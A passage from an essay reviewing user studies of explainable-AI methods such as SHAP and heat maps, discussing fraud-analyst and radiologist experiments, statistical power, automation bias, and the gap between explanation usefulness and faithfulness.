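Their null result is also limited by the small number of frauds, since 500 payments with a fraud rate of 15% gave only about 75 per condition. The analysts caught 49% of them with the score alone and 38% with TreeSHAP. By a rough calculation, the true difference could be anywhere from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 5. The experiment therefore provides little support for using SHAP in this job, but it can't exclude a modest benefit or a serious harm.

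Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the contrast with the 2021 result to their more realistic design. That is plausible, but they changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the experiment which change mattered. Explanations no longer improved accuracy either, so the choice of measure doesn't fully account for the difference. The three analysts also had more experience by then, and the gain in 2021 could have been partly luck.

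### Confidence without better decisions

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of SHAP in a larger experiment. It collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people on five datasets, which covered maternal health, credit, home loans, income and card fraud. Participants saw a risk score, a bar chart of the four features with the highest attribution scores, and short sentences based on them. Only the value function behind the chart differed between the SHAP versions. Some cases were shown without an explanation.

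The table shows five of the eight versions. An odds ratio of 1 means the odds were the same as with no explanation. The last column shows how often the chart's top feature was also the top feature in a long run of KernelSHAP.

| Version | Odds ratio for a correct decision | Odds ratio for higher confidence | Top feature correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 80% |
| Marginal, with each unknown feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 82% |
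| Average values as the reference | 1.05 | 1.49 | 83% |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 63% |
| Counterfactual cases as the reference | 1.02 | 1.55 | 53% |

No version significantly improved accuracy. Confidence clearly increased with the last three versions in the table, but the increase for marginal SHAP could easily be chance. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' conclusion that explanations consistently increased confidence is therefore too broad.

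The last column matters because participants didn't see exact values. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the SHAP values so that it could produce explanations within milliseconds. They report high fidelity, which is hard to accept for the counterfactual version because it got the top feature wrong almost half the time. The counterfactual and conditional versions had the least accurate scores, yet they raised confidence the most. People's confidence in an explanation therefore doesn't even show that the software calculated it correctly.

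The accuracy results are less conclusive than they look. If people made the right decision 70% of the time without an explanation, the uncertainty in the odds ratio for the second version in the table means they could be right anywhere from about 65% to about 80% of the time with one. Most participants were also not experts. Only five of the 37 were professional fraud analysts, and no more than 38% of participants claimed to know the field for any dataset. The professionals were no more accurate than the others.

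Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that confidence without accuracy is a sign of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when it is wrong. Their worry is reasonable, but they measured people's confidence, which can rise even when people disagree with the model.

They also tested whether automatic measures, including deletion and insertion scores, predicted which explanations people would find clear or feel confident about. None was positively associated with either. They rightly conclude that such measures can't replace studies with people. The measures may still be good tests of faithfulness, because a faithful explanation of a complicated model may well be confusing.

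### When explanations seem to help

Some studies with professionals have had better results. In a 2018 study described by Amarasinghe and colleagues, Lundberg and others asked five anaesthetists to predict from records of past operations when a patient's blood oxygen would fall too low. The anaesthetists did better with a model's prediction and its SHAP explanation than with their own knowledge alone. But nobody tested them with the prediction alone, so it may have produced the whole improvement. In the later fraud experiment, the risk score alone raised accuracy by almost six points, and adding SHAP did not raise it further.

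Haas and colleagues cite a study that made the right comparison, though with heat maps instead of SHAP. Radiologists who saw heat maps diagnosed more accurately than those who used a system without explanations, but they were less likely to overrule the system when it was wrong.

Both effects can occur together if the system is usually right. Suppose radiologists without heat maps accept 80% of its correct diagnoses and overrule 50% of its wrong ones, while those with heat maps accept 90% and overrule 30%. The following percentages come from these invented rates.

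| Share of the system's diagnoses that are correct | Radiologists' accuracy without heat maps | Radiologists' accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 77% | 84% |
| 50% | 65% | 60% |

A trial at a hospital where the model works well would show a benefit from the heat maps. The same heat maps would do harm if the model were moved to a hospital with a different text marker and its performance collapsed. To detect this harm, a trial needs enough cases in which the model is wrong, and researchers should report those cases separately.

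### Faults that recur across user studies

Suh and colleagues found that few papers on explainable AI include any test with people. The tests that do exist are often inconclusive. *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 607 papers with user studies. Most lacked at least some of the information or controls needed to judge the result, such as enough detail to repeat the study, a discussion of its limitations, a baseline or a placebo explanation. Most also used participants and settings that had little in common with the intended application.

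Realistic tests are rare even where user studies are common. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps from 52 publications. Almost all were experiments, and only one was a work sample, in which people do part of their actual job. About half the publications were mainly about a new technique, with a user study added, so the researchers had a reason to hope for a good result.

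Copying an established design doesn't solve the problem. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) argues that researchers tend to reuse questionable protocols, and that their findings are hard to compare and may not apply to real settings.

Pičulin and colleagues want the field to rely less on functional evaluation, meaning tests that involve no people. Their argument is persuasive for claims about usefulness, since only tests with people can show whether explanations improve their decisions. It is less persuasive for faithfulness, because having more radiologists look at heat maps could not replace swapping the marker and running the model again.

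### Why performance doesn't settle faithfulness

People can make better decisions with an explanation that doesn't describe the model. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) reports experiments on choosing suitable reviewers for scientific papers. The researchers highlighted sentences in a submitted paper that were similar to sentences in a reviewer's profile. The highlights came from comparing the two texts and didn't describe how any model worked. People did better with them than with no explanation or with explanations of the model.

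The highlights presumably helped because they pointed to relevant passages. A SHAP chart could likewise help a fraud analyst by drawing attention to a suspicious delivery address, even if the model had not used the address and the attribution was therefore wrong.

A faithful explanation can also have no effect on an expert's judgment, as when a heat map marks a lesion the radiologist has already found. If a trial uses one sound model throughout, participants may never learn anything new from the explanations.

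Even when a faithful explanation helps experts, the effect may be too small for most studies to detect. Suppose an analyst follows a model that is wrong in 20% of cases, and a faithful explanation lets her correct a quarter of those errors. Her accuracy would rise from 80% to 85%. Researchers would need about 900 independent cases in each condition to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference, but the larger of the two fraud experiments had 500.

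People's performance on a task is better evidence that an explanation is faithful when the correct answer depends on the model rather than the world. In a forward simulation test, people see explanations and then predict what the model will do with new inputs. If they rely on a false explanation, their predictions should get worse. Weerts and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Štrumbelj and Kononenko in which explanations based on Shapley values made people significantly better at predicting the model's output.

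A failure is harder to interpret because two models can give one applicant the same correct SHAP values but treat other applicants differently, as in the loan example. Amarasinghe and colleagues also rightly object that forward simulation is unrealistic, since no fraud analyst's job is to guess a model's output.

Researchers could study a more realistic decision by using models with known faults. They might give radiologists 20 X-ray models, ten of which rely on the marker, and ask which ones are safe to install at a third hospital. Hospitals do ask doctors to make this kind of judgment, and the researchers would know the right answers because they had tested each model by swapping the markers. Some radiologists would see each model's own heat maps, some would see maps from a different model, and some would see only the predictions. If radiologists chose better with a model's own maps than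 with another model's, the maps must have contained true information about the models. Radiologists might still miss a fault that doesn't show up as a bright patch in the corner of an image.
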